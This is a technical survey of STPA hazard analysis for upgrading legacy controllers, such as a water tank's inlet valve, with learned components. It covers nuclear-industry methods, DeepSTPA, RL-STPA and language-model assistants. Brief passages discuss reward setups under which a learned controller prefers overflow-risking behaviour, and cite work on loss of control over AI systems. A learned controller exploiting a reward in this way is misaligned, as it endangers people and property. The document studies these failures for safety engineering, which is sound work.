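The Indonesian investigators, KNKT, reported in 2019 that the assumptions about how crews would respond to a malfunction had followed industry guidelines but were wrong. In STPA terms, Boeing changed the size of a command, the feedback that triggered it and the pilots' means of stopping it. Each change calls for reconsidering when the command is unsafe. Such an analysis, done without hindsight, might not have prevented the crashes. KNKT also listed factors in maintenance and the flight manuals.

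### Rebuilding the old control structure

The analyst first draws the control structure as it actually exists, which may differ from the documents. The evidence is in the code, wiring, alarm settings, operating procedures and incident records, and each tends to contain something the others lack.

The guide in Consulting-Specifying Engineer starts with a snapshot of the existing system that includes software and firmware versions, configuration backups and a list of every input and output, if possible down to the terminal and wire label. Where the software database and the drawings disagree, someone checks the wiring in the field. The engineers then write a control description for each area, in prose or as a cause-and-effect matrix, which links each triggering condition to the equipment's response. For every loop, the description gives the inputs, outputs, alarms, set points, permissives (conditions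 that must hold before a command takes effect) and interlocks (which block or force a command).

The analyst then asks of each item what it prevents. For the old tank, the list might begin like this.

| Where the engineer finds it | What the old tank has | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | A line that blocks "open inlet" while the pump is off | Not known at first |
| Alarm settings | A low-level alarm at the operator's desk | H-2, if the operator stops the pump in time |
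| Operating procedure | Staff fill the tank by hand after cleaning, and one person stays at the gauge | H-1 |
| Wiring | The hand switch for filling bypasses the controller | Nothing; it gives the valve a second source of commands |

The wiring includes a direct control path from the operator to the valve that is missing from the control structure diagram drawn from the documents. Constraints C-1 and C-2 do not cover this path because they apply only to the inlet controller.

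The 61508 Association's *Guidance for the Management of Legacy Safety Systems* (2011) recommends a similar list for process plants outside the nuclear industry. The association is a British group named after IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and programmable safety equipment. By "legacy" it means safety systems installed before that standard appeared in 1998. This register records the plant area, the hazardous situation, the hazard, the safety function, the protective equipment and how much the equipment reduces the risk. It includes hazards that have no protection and those controlled only by a mechanical device.

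Operations staff, process engineers, people who know the controls and a safety systems specialist fill in the register at a workshop. The guidance calls for them to record the sources and frequency of demands, which are occasions when a protective system had to act. This matters for an upgrade because if a trip acts twice a month, someone may have credited the ordinary controller with protection that the trip provides. If the case for an old system rests on its history, memories are not enough. The guidance requires a recorded history or a supporting engineering argument.

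Nobody has to replace an old system merely because the standard exists. The 61508 Association expects that applying the standard in full to every old system would cost a great deal, reduce risk only slightly and take experts away from more useful work. But anyone who modifies or replaces a safety-related system should generally first carry out a functional safety assessment, which includes deciding the integrity level the system needs.

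Staff following this guidance would find a trip on the old tank but might miss the line about the pump. They would begin with all trips and protection systems, because many plants struggle to tell which of them matter for safety. The pump line is in the ordinary control program, where nobody would look for a trip. The register also centres on harm to people, so damage to the pump (L-2) would be an optional entry. The analyst therefore has to read through the ordinary control code too.

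### Recovering the logic with a language model

Reading old code takes time, and some owners no longer have the source code, only the compiled version in the controller. The plant's data archive may still hold years of inputs and outputs. In *Trace2ST*, Chang and Khan (2026) tested whether a large language model could rebuild a controller's program from such records alone.

The study ran 47 programs from two public collections in software and logged 4,000 control cycles for each. The model, Claude, received a compressed summary of each log and never saw the original program. Claude then wrote a candidate program, and a separate tool ran the candidate on the recorded inputs and returned any mismatches with the log. Claude could request this check at most three times per program. Of the 47 candidates, 43 reproduced the log exactly.

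The candidates did worse on new inputs. On a fresh random sequence, they matched the originals on 94% of cycles on average, and 25 of the 45 tested matched on every cycle. Chang and Khan also designed inputs to trigger rare behaviour, such as a reset after a fault. On these inputs, average agreement fell to 83%, and only 12 of 47 candidates matched on every cycle. Agreement for one program, a pulse generator, fell from 100% to 13%.

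Most of the errors were in branches that the log had never exercised. For the 31 programs with any mismatch on the rare-behaviour inputs, Chang and Khan gave the model a second log that did exercise such branches. Agreement on a further set of rare-behaviour inputs rose from 80% to 98%, although 11 of the 31 candidates still made some error. A conventional method that builds a state machine from the log reached 97% agreement on the recording but only 40% on new inputs.

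Thirty of the programs came with a total of 275 written rules, 201 of which concerned safety. Candidates built from the ordinary log satisfied 250 rules, rising to 271 after the second round. The original programs satisfied 273. They broke the other two because of defects in the programs, one of which allowed someone to set the "high-high" limit below the "high" limit. Recovering old logic can therefore reveal mistakes that an owner would not want to copy.

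An old plant is harder than most of this benchmark. The benchmark's logs were clean and had ten samples per second, while a plant archive typically stores one. The thirty programs with written rules share a basic structure and amount to perhaps five to eight distinct types, and all the results come from one family of models. Chang and Khan also ran one trial on a water-treatment testbed with a real industrial controller. From 24 hours of data, the model recovered control laws for a valve and a pump that closely matched their recorded commands over 64 unseen hours.

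The pattern of errors is more worrying for an upgrade than the average. Safety limits act rarely, so they tend to be in branches of the code that a log misses. The tank's log shows the inlet closed whenever the pump was off. A line of code may have kept it closed, or the tank may not have needed water at those times. An engineer can find out by running a spare controller on a bench, simulating a low level with the pump off, and checking whether it commands "open inlet". Trying this on the live tank would risk the overflow that the line of code may exist to prevent.

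Even a perfect model of the old program describes what the controller does without explaining why a given line of code is there. The analyst still has to decide which parts of that behaviour are requirements.

### Redrawing the structure and repeating the analysis

After documenting the old control structure, the analyst draws the new one and compares the two arrow by arrow. Arrows may have been added or removed, or may carry something different between the same boxes. A controller may also have gained or lost authority over a command. For each change, the analyst lists the constraints that the old arrangement enforced and either assigns each one to a part of the new system or records why the new system no longer needs it. The analyst then rechecks every affected command against the four types of unsafe control action.

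A command can need this treatment even if its name and destination stay the same. Suppose an operator used to change the tank's target level twice a day and software now changes it every minute. The arrow looks the same on both diagrams, but a valve that takes 20 seconds to close may now be moving much of the time.

Changes of authority need particular attention because the old constraint may have been a person's skill. NEI's *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades* describes a four-year upgrade that began in 2006 at two Duke Energy power stations, McGuire and Catawba. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator.) The new equipment could automatically control the water level in the steam generators at low power. Operators had previously done this by hand, which was difficult enough that it sometimes tripped the reactor. NEI presents the change as an improvement,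 and it probably was. An analyst would still want to know what the operators watched for, since the automatic controller responds only to the signals connected to it.

### Four places for a learned component

How much an upgrade changes depends on where the owner puts the learned component. The tank's owner could use it to replace the inlet controller, to set targets for the old controller, to advise the operator, or to estimate a state that the old controller relies on.

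| Placement | Commands that change | Feedback that changes | Where two controllers can conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the controller | "Open inlet" has a new source | Prices and forecasts join the level and pump signals | The new controller and the hand switch, or an old controller kept in reserve, both command the valve |
| Setting targets | A new command, "set target level", goes to the old controller | The learned component needs the level, the pump status and the old controller's mode | The operator and the learned component both set the target |
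| Advising the operator | None on paper | The operator receives recommendations | The advice and an alarm or procedure call for opposite actions |
| Estimating a state | None | An estimate replaces or supplements the level reading | Two controllers use different values for the same level |

Replacing the controller with the learned component also removes the entire old program. The analyst then has to repeat the whole analysis of "open inlet" and decide what will enforce each unwritten constraint in the new system. If the owner keeps the old controller as a fallback, the design must also specify which of the two has authority over the valve at any moment.

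Setting targets preserves more of what the old system enforced because it leaves the old program in place, including the pump line. The weak point is the new command. Operators may never have entered a target above 4.5 m, so nobody had a reason to program a check, and the old controller may accept 4.9 m. If the link to the learned component fails, the old controller may also go on following the last target all night, even after the conditions it was meant for have changed. And if an operator lowers the target before cleaning the tank, the learned component might raise it again a minute later.

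A learned component that only advises the operator cannot control the equipment directly. The analyst re-examines the operator's commands with the advice as one of the inputs. The operator's review protects the system only if the operator has the time and information to disagree. If operators accept every recommendation because earlier ones were fine, the learned component is controlling the tank in practice, and the analyst should treat its output as a command.

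Changing how the system estimates its state affects every command that depends on the estimate, even though it looks like the smallest change on the diagram. Suppose a neural network calculates the tank's level from several signals, including the position of the valve. The unsafe control actions stay the same, because they refer to the true level, but the loss scenarios change. An old sensor with a broken wire gives an invalid signal, but the network may keep producing a plausible number. Constraint C-5, which requires a rising reading while the tank fills, can also fail to catch a frozen level sensor, because a network trained on data where the level usually rises when the valve is open may still report the expected rise.

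An estimate can also make two controllers conflict. If the inlet controller uses the estimate while the pump's protection uses the raw sensor, a high estimate may keep the inlet closed while a low sensor reading keeps stopping the pump.

### HAZCADS and the regulator's response

In nuclear power, STPA has become part of an established procedure for digital upgrades. EPRI combined it with fault trees in a method called HAZCADS (Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems). According to EPRI's *Digital Systems Engineering Framework*, STPA finds the unsafe control actions, while fault trees deal with random hardware failures and show how much each failure matters to an outcome such as reactor core damage. A combined tree can include both unsafe commands and hardware failures such as a broken pump, so the analyst can pick out the combinations that involve no hardware failure.

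HAZCADS then uses the fault trees and risk matrices to set a risk reduction target for the unsafe control actions. Other EPRI procedures identify the loss scenarios for reliability, cyber security, human factors and electromagnetic interference, and score possible safeguards against the target. The designers revise the system and the cycle repeats. This partly answers the objection that STPA gives no sense of priority. It still doesn't provide the missing probabilities, and EPRI notes that there is no consensus method for estimating how likely systematic errors in digital equipment are.

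The evidence that HAZCADS works comes mostly from EPRI. NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Joint Digital Instrumentation and Control Materials Structures* (2023), an uncorrected transcript, records EPRI's Matt Gibson describing its trials to the regulator's safety advisers. These were again blind trials on real events, in which the team received the technical data that the original designers had. Gibson put the success rate close to 100%. He attributed this less to HAZCADS being perfect than to engineers' earlier methods being unsystematic, and mentioned an organisation whose best people brainstormed for three weeks and still missed the problems.

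Such a trial resembles the task in an upgrade, but in that account Gibson gave no counts of events or false alarms to support the figure.

The NRC has also tried STPA with its own staff. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) reports on seminars and workshops with 59 participants. The staff learned the method and found real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. However, Thomas led the study himself, and the summary of its findings doesn't give the number of flaws. Participants said they lacked guidance for reviewing a safety case based on STPA, criteria for judging whether the analysts were competent, and enough practice to know how much the result depends on who does the analysis.

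These gaps became important when the nuclear industry proposed a new way to address common-cause failure, in which one design defect disables several channels meant to back each other up, as happened with Ariane 5's two inertial units. Nuclear plants have traditionally guarded against this with a second system of a different design. NEI's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure in High Safety-Significant Safety-Related Digital I&C* (2023), a draft on instrumentation and control (I&C), argues that different designs add cost and complexity and still miss some causes. Under its proposal, a plant would use the results of HAZCADS and EPRI's reliability procedure to show that it has dealt with common-cause failures.

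The regulator has moved cautiously. NRC staff asked whether NEI wanted them to endorse STPA in general or to have each applicant show that its own analysis was adequate. Checking each application would require expertise that the staff had said they lacked. In March 2024 the NRC released NEI's *Request to Return and Replace Nuclear Energy Institute Technical Report NEI 20-07*, which concerned the same guidance. An NRC *Public Meeting Schedule* (2025) shows that the two sides were still at the pre-submittal stage that July, with a table-top exercise planned to demonstrate the method. The industry's engineers regularly use STPA, but NEI and the NRC were still negotiating how much weight it would carry as evidence. None of this work depended on a learned component.

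### Deciding whether to keep the tank's rule

The context table for "open inlet" does not require the old pump line. C-1 and C-2 already forbid the command when the reading is high or the signal is invalid, so the line matters only in row 2, where the level is below 4.70 m, the pump is off and the signal is valid. That row lists "no hazard" both for opening the inlet and for keeping it closed, so a supplier who works from the table is free to let the new controller open it.

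The engineer cannot simply copy the line into the new controller either. The level rises only while the pump is off, so with the line in place the old controller could pass water through the tank but could not fill it. Staff therefore filled it by hand after cleaning. The owner's plan to fill the tank in cheap hours depends on the command that the line blocks. A learned component that only set targets for the old controller would save nothing, because the line would still block that command.

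So the engineer needs to know what the line is for. Suppose the program file is dated two weeks after an entry in the incident book that records water on the floor, a stuck level reading and the pump off. This suggests that someone added the line after an overflow with a frozen sensor. The figures for the tank show whether that danger still exists.

In the worst case, the sensor freezes just below 4.70 m and C-5 acts too late. The water may already be at almost 4.75 m, because the sensor may read low. If the new controller is filling the tank with the pump off, the water rises by 0.20 m before C-5 takes effect and by another 0.25 m while the valve closes. That would bring the level to 5.20 m in a taller tank, so about 2 m³ spills over the edge of this one.

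If the sensor freezes in the same way with the old line in force, the level cannot rise while the pump runs. When the pump stops, the line drops the command at once, and the level rises by only the 0.25 m that enters as the valve closes, to 5.0 m at most. Repeated stops could push the level higher if the valve opens faster than it closes. But this protection does not depend on the level sensor, and none of the constraints written so far can replace it.

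The table omits this because its third variable records only whether the signal is valid, and a frozen sensor's signal looks valid. Adding "valid but false" as another value would forbid opening the inlet in row 2, as the old line does. It would also cause a conflict in row 1, where the pump is running. The controller could not distinguish a nearly empty tank from a nearly full one, so both giving and withholding the command would be hazardous. Resolving this conflict requires something beyond the controller's existing inputs.

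The engineer can keep the old rule, replace it with something that prevents the same overflow, or drop it and record the reason. Keeping it is the sensible default while its purpose is unknown, because a wrong decision to keep it costs some electricity and a wrong decision to drop it can flood the building. Here the purpose is reasonably clear and the rule defeats the upgrade, so the engineer replaces it:

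- C-6: The inlet controller must not give "open inlet" while the pump is off, unless a working high-water switch, independent of the level sensor, can close the inlet in time to prevent an overflow. [UCA-2, UCA-4]

The old rule applies in full until someone has installed and tested that switch. If the incident book had been blank, the engineer could still have found the frozen-sensor case by imagining a fault in each sensor and actuator in turn and asking whether the line would help. Finding no such case would not prove the line useless, and dropping it would then need approval from someone with authority over plant changes.

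The old line has also shaped the plant's records. In normal operation, the inlet was open with the pump off only for the few seconds the valve took to close. A controller trained on those records would have almost no examples of filling the tank, the task its owner is buying it for.

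## How the hazard analysis changes when a controller is learned

The tank's owner decides to replace the old inlet controller with a learned one. It will take the level, the pump status and the electricity price as inputs and command the valve. Most of the hazard analysis still applies, because it concerns which commands are unsafe and in which contexts, but the analyst has to search for causes differently.

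### What carries over

The losses, hazards and unsafe control actions stay the same when the controller is learned. The losses and hazards concern water and a pump, and giving "open inlet" at 4.80 m can flood the building whether the command comes from a relay, a line of code or a neural network. An analyst can therefore finish the table of unsafe control actions before the controller is trained, and a tester can later recreate the conditions in each row and check the output.

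The context table needs no column for the electricity price, because the price affects when the learned controller opens the inlet but not whether opening it is dangerous. The price does appear in the loss scenarios, where a sudden drop may trigger the unsafe command.

A different kind of output would add entries to the table. Suppose the learned controller can command any valve position from 0 to 100%, and the flow is proportional to the opening. With the pump running and the level at a low limit of 0.5 m, a command to open the inlet by 10% appears to comply with C-3, but the tank still runs dry in about 28 seconds. The analyst would add "gives 'open inlet' with too small an opening".

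In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried ordinary STPA on three systems: a statistical model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning controller for an insulin pump, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the steps "readily apply", with a few adaptations, and turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE. The insulin controller is the closest to the tank because it commands a pump with no human in the loop. One of its unsafe control actions, failing to release the insulin the patient needs at a given time, has the same form as UCA-1. The lead author carried out all three analyses, and experts and co-authors checked them, so the finding reflects mainly one analyst's experience.

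Finishing the table early also saves money. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), which describes a tool for plant operators, recommends STPA for systems that include AI and notes that early safety work avoids expensive retrofits. Retrofitting a learned controller can require collecting new data and retraining it.

### Causes that nobody can read off the controller

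In the fourth step of STPA, the analyst considers whether the control algorithm is flawed and whether the process model matches the process. On the old tank controller, an engineer could check both by reading the program, which had a named variable for the pump's status and a line that used it.

The learned controller may contain no single number that represents "the pump is off". If the pump ran in every low-price hour on record, a rule that uses the price and ignores the pump signal fits the records as well as one that uses the signal, and training could produce either. An engineer can hold the other inputs fixed, switch the pump signal from "running" to "off" and see whether the command changes. This shows how the controller responds at the levels and prices tested, but not at values between them.

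Rismani and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they drew system boundaries. Developers choose the architecture and the training data, but they do not control what the model learns and sometimes do not understand it. The analyst therefore has to look for causes in what developers do control. In the tank example, there are several possible causes of this kind for UCA-4, in which the controller keeps the inlet open after the level has reached 4.70 m.

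| Where the cause arises | How it could lead to UCA-4 |
|---|---|
| Training data | The pump ran in every cheap hour on record, so the data show an open inlet without a rising level |
| Reward | The savings from filling to the brim outweigh the penalty for a rare overflow |
| Simulator | The simulated valve closes at once, so a late command costs nothing in training |
| Retraining | A new version, trained on months without pump maintenance, loses a response that the previous version had |

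A larger penalty can only partly correct the reward. Suppose that filling the tank to the brim earns *g* extra points a night and causes an overflow with probability *p*, and that each overflow deducts *P* points. Filling to the brim then raises the average reward whenever *g* is greater than *pP*. With *g* = 3 and *P* = 100, this is true as long as the tank overflows on fewer than 3% of nights. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points lowers that threshold to 0.3%, which is still about one overflow a year. No finite penalty lowers it to zero, so a penalty cannot express the requirement that the tank must not overflow.

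Even with a good reward, a controller can learn unsafe behaviour if the simulator is inaccurate. If the simulated valve closes instantly and the reward penalises only overflows, the controller can learn to hold the inlet open until the water reaches 4.95 m. The real valve lets in another 0.25 m of water while it closes, so the tank overflows.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) keeps the handbook's method and adds prompts to its standard list of causes. The prompts describe how AI may produce a bad control algorithm or a wrong process model, and also cover the controlled process, sensors, actuators and delays. The paper is about people losing control of AI systems in general. It covers only a simple type of control system in its operating phase, and leaves systems that change their own training for later work.

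### Drawing the developers as controllers

If the causes lie in development, the analyst can extend the control structure upwards until it includes the people responsible. In the tank's diagram, a training team now sits above the inlet controller. Its commands include "choose training data", "set reward" and "install new version", and its feedback consists of test results and incident reports. The four types of unsafe control action apply to these commands too. One entry would be "the training team installs a new version while its training data contain no filling with the pump off [H-1]". Inverting the entries gives constraints on people:

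- D-1: The training team must not install a version whose training data contain no filling with the pump off. [UCA-4]
- D-2: The training team must not train the controller on a simulated valve that closes faster than the real one. [UCA-4]

Rismani and colleagues drew nine diagrams of this kind, covering data collection, model building and use. Many of the controllers in them were people. In the sepsis case, an unsafe action by the data team would be to select input variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. A model trained on those variables could score well without giving an earlier warning than the doctor.

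A common loss scenario in the three cases was missing feedback between teams, for example when model developers use a dataset that another team collected earlier and cannot ask that team about it. This can easily happen in an upgrade, where the contractor who trains the tank's controller may receive the plant's archive and never speak to the staff who filled the tank by hand.

### DeepSTPA

Qi, Dong and colleagues proposed going further in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). They first surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned parts, mostly vehicles, ships and robots. According to their table, 14 of the papers used the method unmodified, and many of the others combined it with another technique such as fault trees. All but two modelled only the system in operation, and none examined the inside of the learned component.

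The DeepSTPA method fills both gaps. It adds control loops for each stage of development, from preparing the data or the simulated environment to deployment. It also adds loops for the layers of the neural network, treating the data passed from one layer to the next as control actions.

The worked example is an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning. Ordinary STPA shows that the learned component may not give the correct braking signal. DeepSTPA adds unsafe actions by the developers, such as writing a reward function that omits a secondary goal, and unsafe actions inside the network. For example, a convolutional layer scans its input through a small window that moves in steps, and it may miss detail in real scenes if the window or the step is too large.

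The development loops are useful, and the tank's D-1 comes from the same idea. The layer loops are harder to defend. "The step is too large" describes a design choice without giving a context, so by the handbook's standards it is a cause of the missing braking signal and belongs in the handbook's fourth step. It also doesn't specify which step sizes are too large, which an engineer would have to find out by testing the whole component. The requirements that follow from the case are standard training techniques, such as varying the training data and reshaping the reward, and a team could adopt all of them and still produce a car that fails to brake.

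Qi and colleagues compared STPA with DeepSTPA, the method they invented, on six attributes. They rated STPA as identifying hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA as doing so "comprehensively", but with high time demands and difficulty where STPA's were low. They did not support these ratings with hazard counts or independent analysts. Their STPA baseline was an earlier study's control loop of sensors, controller and actuators. Adding loops to it adds commands, and more commands yield more unsafe control actions, so DeepSTPA was nearly certain to appear more comprehensive. An ordinary STPA whose diagram included the developers would have been a fairer baseline.

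The Liverpool group had already tried a similar idea with HAZOP. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) analysed an underwater vehicle that finds its own dock. They gave the old guide words new meanings for the development stage, so that "less" meant too little data instead of, for example, too little water. They also introduced the term "latent hazard" for a problem that cannot cause harm directly. One example is low accuracy in recognising objects, whose causes include mislabelled training images. The term separates dangerous commands from the development flaws behind them, whereas DeepSTPA puts both in one list.

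### A learned layer above the old controller

An owner who is reluctant to remove the old controller can keep it and add a learned component that monitors it and changes its settings. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) provides a version of STPA that fits this arrangement, although it is designed for systems that reconfigure themselves, whether or not they learn. In such systems, a managed system controls the physical process, and a managing system monitors the managed system and changes its settings. Earlier methods mostly assumed that the managing system works as intended, but Diemert and Weber also analyse its commands.

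They sort the changes the managing system can make into four types and list what the analyst must consider for each. Suppose the tank's owner keeps the old controller, deletes the pump line once the high-water switch is working, and adds a learned scheduler that sets the target level.

| Type of change | Example on the tank | What the analyst must consider |
|---|---|---|
| 0: does not affect safety functions | The scheduler changes how often it records the level | Frequent requests for data may overload the old controller |
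| I: picks from options that are always safe | Targets of 2, 3 or 4 m, each shown to be safe in all conditions | A defect may produce a target that is not on the list |
| II: picks from options that are safe under stated conditions | Filling with the pump off, allowed only while the high-water switch works | The scheduler's record of the switch may be out of date |
| III: creates options while running | Any target at any time | The fallback to a safe setting may come late or not at all |

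The classification gives the owner a reason to ask for a more limited learned component. If the learned scheduler can only choose among three targets, engineers can check all three in advance and then only have to check whether any other target could be passed on. Type 0 deserves particular attention in an old plant, because an old programmable controller may have no spare computing power.

Diemert and Weber applied the method to a toy water heater, a wireless sensor network and an underwater vehicle. The heater's managing system selects control settings to suit the current conditions. The heater had one hazard, excessive temperature, and the analysis produced 8 unsafe control actions, 12 loss scenarios and 15 safety measures. One unsafe action is a late update to the record of the incoming flow, which may lead the system to select settings for conditions that no longer hold. For the underwater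 vehicle, the analysis produced 45 unsafe control actions and 60 scenarios.

These numbers show that the method is usable, and Diemert and Weber claim little more. They concede that it may not improve on plain STPA, and that different analysts might get widely different results. They suggest a controlled trial in which one group uses plain STPA and another uses their method. The method also assumes a managing system with separate parts for monitoring, analysing, planning and executing. A single neural network that maps measurements directly to a target has no such parts to examine.

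### RL-STPA and the drone

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) replace part of the analysis with experiments. They reason that an analyst cannot divide a controller trained by reinforcement learning into modules and examine each one, so they divide the task instead. After the controller is trained on the whole mission, they test it on one phase at a time.

The method keeps the usual first step of naming losses, hazards and constraints. The analyst then splits the mission into subtasks, trains the controller and lists the unsafe control actions for each subtask. To find loss scenarios, testers systematically disturb the simulation, for example with noisy or delayed sensors, slow actuators, wind or fog, and record where the controller fails. The results set limits on where the controller may operate and guide changes to the reward and the training conditions, and the cycle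 then repeats.

The demonstration uses a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest. The drone must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 m/s and drop the package within 0.5 m of the target. The first hazard is violating the minimum separation, and the first constraint is the 0.25 m limit. Senczyszyn and colleagues trained the controller for 20 million time steps and identified three subtasks: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They report results for obstacle avoidance, where the drone has to fly from one side of a tree to a point on the other.

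| Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

They also recorded the flight paths in three conditions, with 20 runs each. Success fell to 90% with a cluster of three trees and no wind. They attribute these failures to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak, and the failures in wind to manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong.

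Even with one tree and no wind, the easiest condition tested, the drone violated the minimum separation, which is the first hazard on the list. The violation is visible in the flight paths but not in the success rates, because every run in that condition counted as a success. The controller therefore fails Senczyszyn and colleagues' own safety constraint, although they conclude that it is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with obstacles of unvarying size and wind up to 4.5 m/s. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the drone usually gets past a single tree in light wind. Even that claim depends on few flights, and a later section on testing covers what 20 runs can establish.

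They responded to the problem by adding a penalty for flying too close and further training stages of 3 million time steps at each wind level. But they give no results from the retrained controller, citing a lack of space, so the paper does not show that the cycle improves safety.

The tests are still the most useful part of the method, and an engineer could apply them to the tank by simulating filling with the pump off while varying the sensor's delay and error, the valve's closing time and the price. Five values of each give 625 combinations, which a computer can run quickly. The drone case shows why the tests should count every breach of C-1, not only overflows. If the controller holds the inlet open at 4.85 m and the pump happens to start in time, the tank does not overflow, and a tester who counts only overflows will call the run a success even though the controller breached C-1.

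Two other features of the method are less convincing. First, the unsafe control actions for the drone treat "obstacle avoidance" as the command, because Senczyszyn and colleagues hold that an analyst cannot specify individual control actions for a black box. But the network's outputs are explicit, so an analyst could write "the controller commands a velocity that takes the drone within 0.25 m of an obstacle" without knowing how the network chose that velocity, and a tester could check for this automatically. Second, testing on a grid can miss changes in performance between the grid points. Success fell from 95% to 55% between 4.5 and 9 m/s, and the published results do not show where in that range it dropped. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that the tests may miss rare cases and that a real drone may fail in ways the simulation does not capture.

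### Language models as assistants

Each extension lengthens STPA, which was already laborious, so several groups have tried giving part of the work to large language models. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. Starting from 20 groups of stakeholders, they identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which the model helped them merge into 50. Identifying hazards for all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

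Hong and colleagues say the model suggested some hazards they would not have anticipated, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. Others are weaker. For example, "System lacks a centralised dashboard" describes a missing solution, which the handbook's approach keeps out of the list of hazards. The fifty hazards also far exceed the number at which Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping them. Hong and colleagues did not test the output's accuracy or count the hazards the model missed. They present their work as a position paper and warn against relying too much on the model, since developers still have to judge severity and think beyond its suggestions.

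Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that language models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy on models that engineers and researchers had built. However, completing an existing analysis is easier than starting one, because somebody has already drawn the control structure.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to the language-model assistant used for the analysis. It lists known faults of such tools, including citations of standards that do not exist, constraints too vague to test and no record of which prompt produced which result. In the paper's own tool, ordinary software creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the language model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. The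 tool also logs every call and blocks the release of a finished report with unresolved errors unless an engineer gives a written reason.

This prevents the model from skipping a type, but the model still writes the list of controllers and commands freely. If that list leaves out the tank's hand switch, which was in the wiring but not in the documents, the software creates no slots for it.

With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, but these counts don't measure how many were correct. The choice of model also matters. Tetteh and colleagues had set eight rules for governing such tools, and when they had the tool analyse its own design, a strong pair of models recovered all eight while a weaker pair recovered three. They scored this by searching the output for set phrases, so even the better result shows only that those phrases appeared.

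### Does a learned controller need a new method?

The researchers who proposed the variants argue that ordinary STPA misses what is distinctive about learning. The survey behind DeepSTPA partly supports them, since 29 of the 31 studies left development out of their control loops. An analyst who follows the usual examples will probably leave it out too, and so would not examine the causes in the tank's data and reward.

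A controller in STPA can be a person or an organisation, and Diemert and Weber note that Leveson's work places human decision-makers above the main controller. Rismani and colleagues modelled developers and data teams as controllers and needed only small adaptations. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), among other papers, applies the usual steps to the most capable general-purpose AI models. Following the steps does not guarantee a testable requirement, however. For example, one constraint in that paper requires safeguards to match the model's actual capabilities at all times, which nobody can test until someone defines how to measure both.

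None of these papers reports a trial in which separate teams analysed the same learned system with the old method and a new one. Until someone runs such a trial, the case for ordinary STPA with the developers included in the control structure is stronger. It covers the data, the reward and retraining with concepts that safety engineers already use, and it avoids the extra work of modelling each layer. Lists of prompts like those of Barrett and colleagues take little effort to add and help analysts who have never worked with a neural network. Systematic disturbance tests are also worth adding, because analysts can no longer learn the control algorithm by reading the controller. These tests can run alongside ordinary STPA without requiring a new version of it.

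For the tank, the engineer would keep the existing table, add the training team to the diagram, and check the simulated fills for breaches of C-1. D-1 and D-2 would govern how the team builds the controller. The team could comply with both, train on thousands of simulated fills, and still deliver a controller that holds the inlet open at 4.80 m under a combination of price and level that nobody had simulated.

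## Can requirements be stated for the learned component itself?

Engineers check conventional software against a specification written beforehand. Teams often turn to machine learning because nobody could write one. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about software that recognises objects in camera images. Nobody has a rule that turns pixel values into "car", so engineers cannot check a network against one.

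The tank is an easier case. Its owner wants a learned controller because nobody knows the cheapest way to schedule the filling, but C-1 states exactly when that controller must not open the inlet. A team can therefore set precise limits on a component's behavior without fully specifying what it should do.

### Training examples as the specification

The National Academies treat a learned component's training examples as its specification, in place of a written functional specification. The committee accepts that this specification will always be incomplete, because no team can collect data for every combination of inputs. For inputs that fall between the examples, safety depends on the component giving intermediate responses, which is hard for some learning algorithms. Suppose the tank's examples show an open inlet at 4.60 m and a closed one at 4.80 m. A controller that closes the inlet at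 4.79 m fits both examples but breaches C-1.

Finding 3-4 of the report therefore calls for designers to specify how much training data a component needs and along which dimensions the data must vary. They first divide the operating domain into scenarios. For each scenario, they train on increasing amounts of data, plot accuracy against the amount of data, and estimate how much more they would need to reach a given accuracy. The committee describes the accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of data, the remaining errors, and the cost of handling those errors elsewhere in the design.

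Finding 3-1 is that learned components have significant error rates, partly because sensors miss things and partly because learning is statistical. Under Finding 3-5, components should report accurate numerical estimates of their uncertainty. According to Finding 3-8, current components fall short of safety-critical standards because training gives little weight to rare events, and developers must redesign them to maintain a verified accuracy throughout the operating domain.

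The examples hardly amount to a specification, because two networks that fit them equally well but behave differently elsewhere would both count as correct. The examples can also be misleading. The committee describes a classifier that told bears from dogs by the snow in the background, a pattern in its training data. The tank's archive, which has almost no fills with the pump off, could mislead a controller in the same way. Judging whether the data are right takes a requirement from outside the data.

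### From a safety requirement to a testable figure

A hazard analysis produces requirements about people, vehicles and water, but a tester can only examine a network's inputs and outputs. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives a procedure for translating such requirements into ones that can be checked from the network's inputs and outputs. The procedure is mainly for supervised learning. It takes the system's safety requirements as given, so it can start from the constraints an STPA produces.

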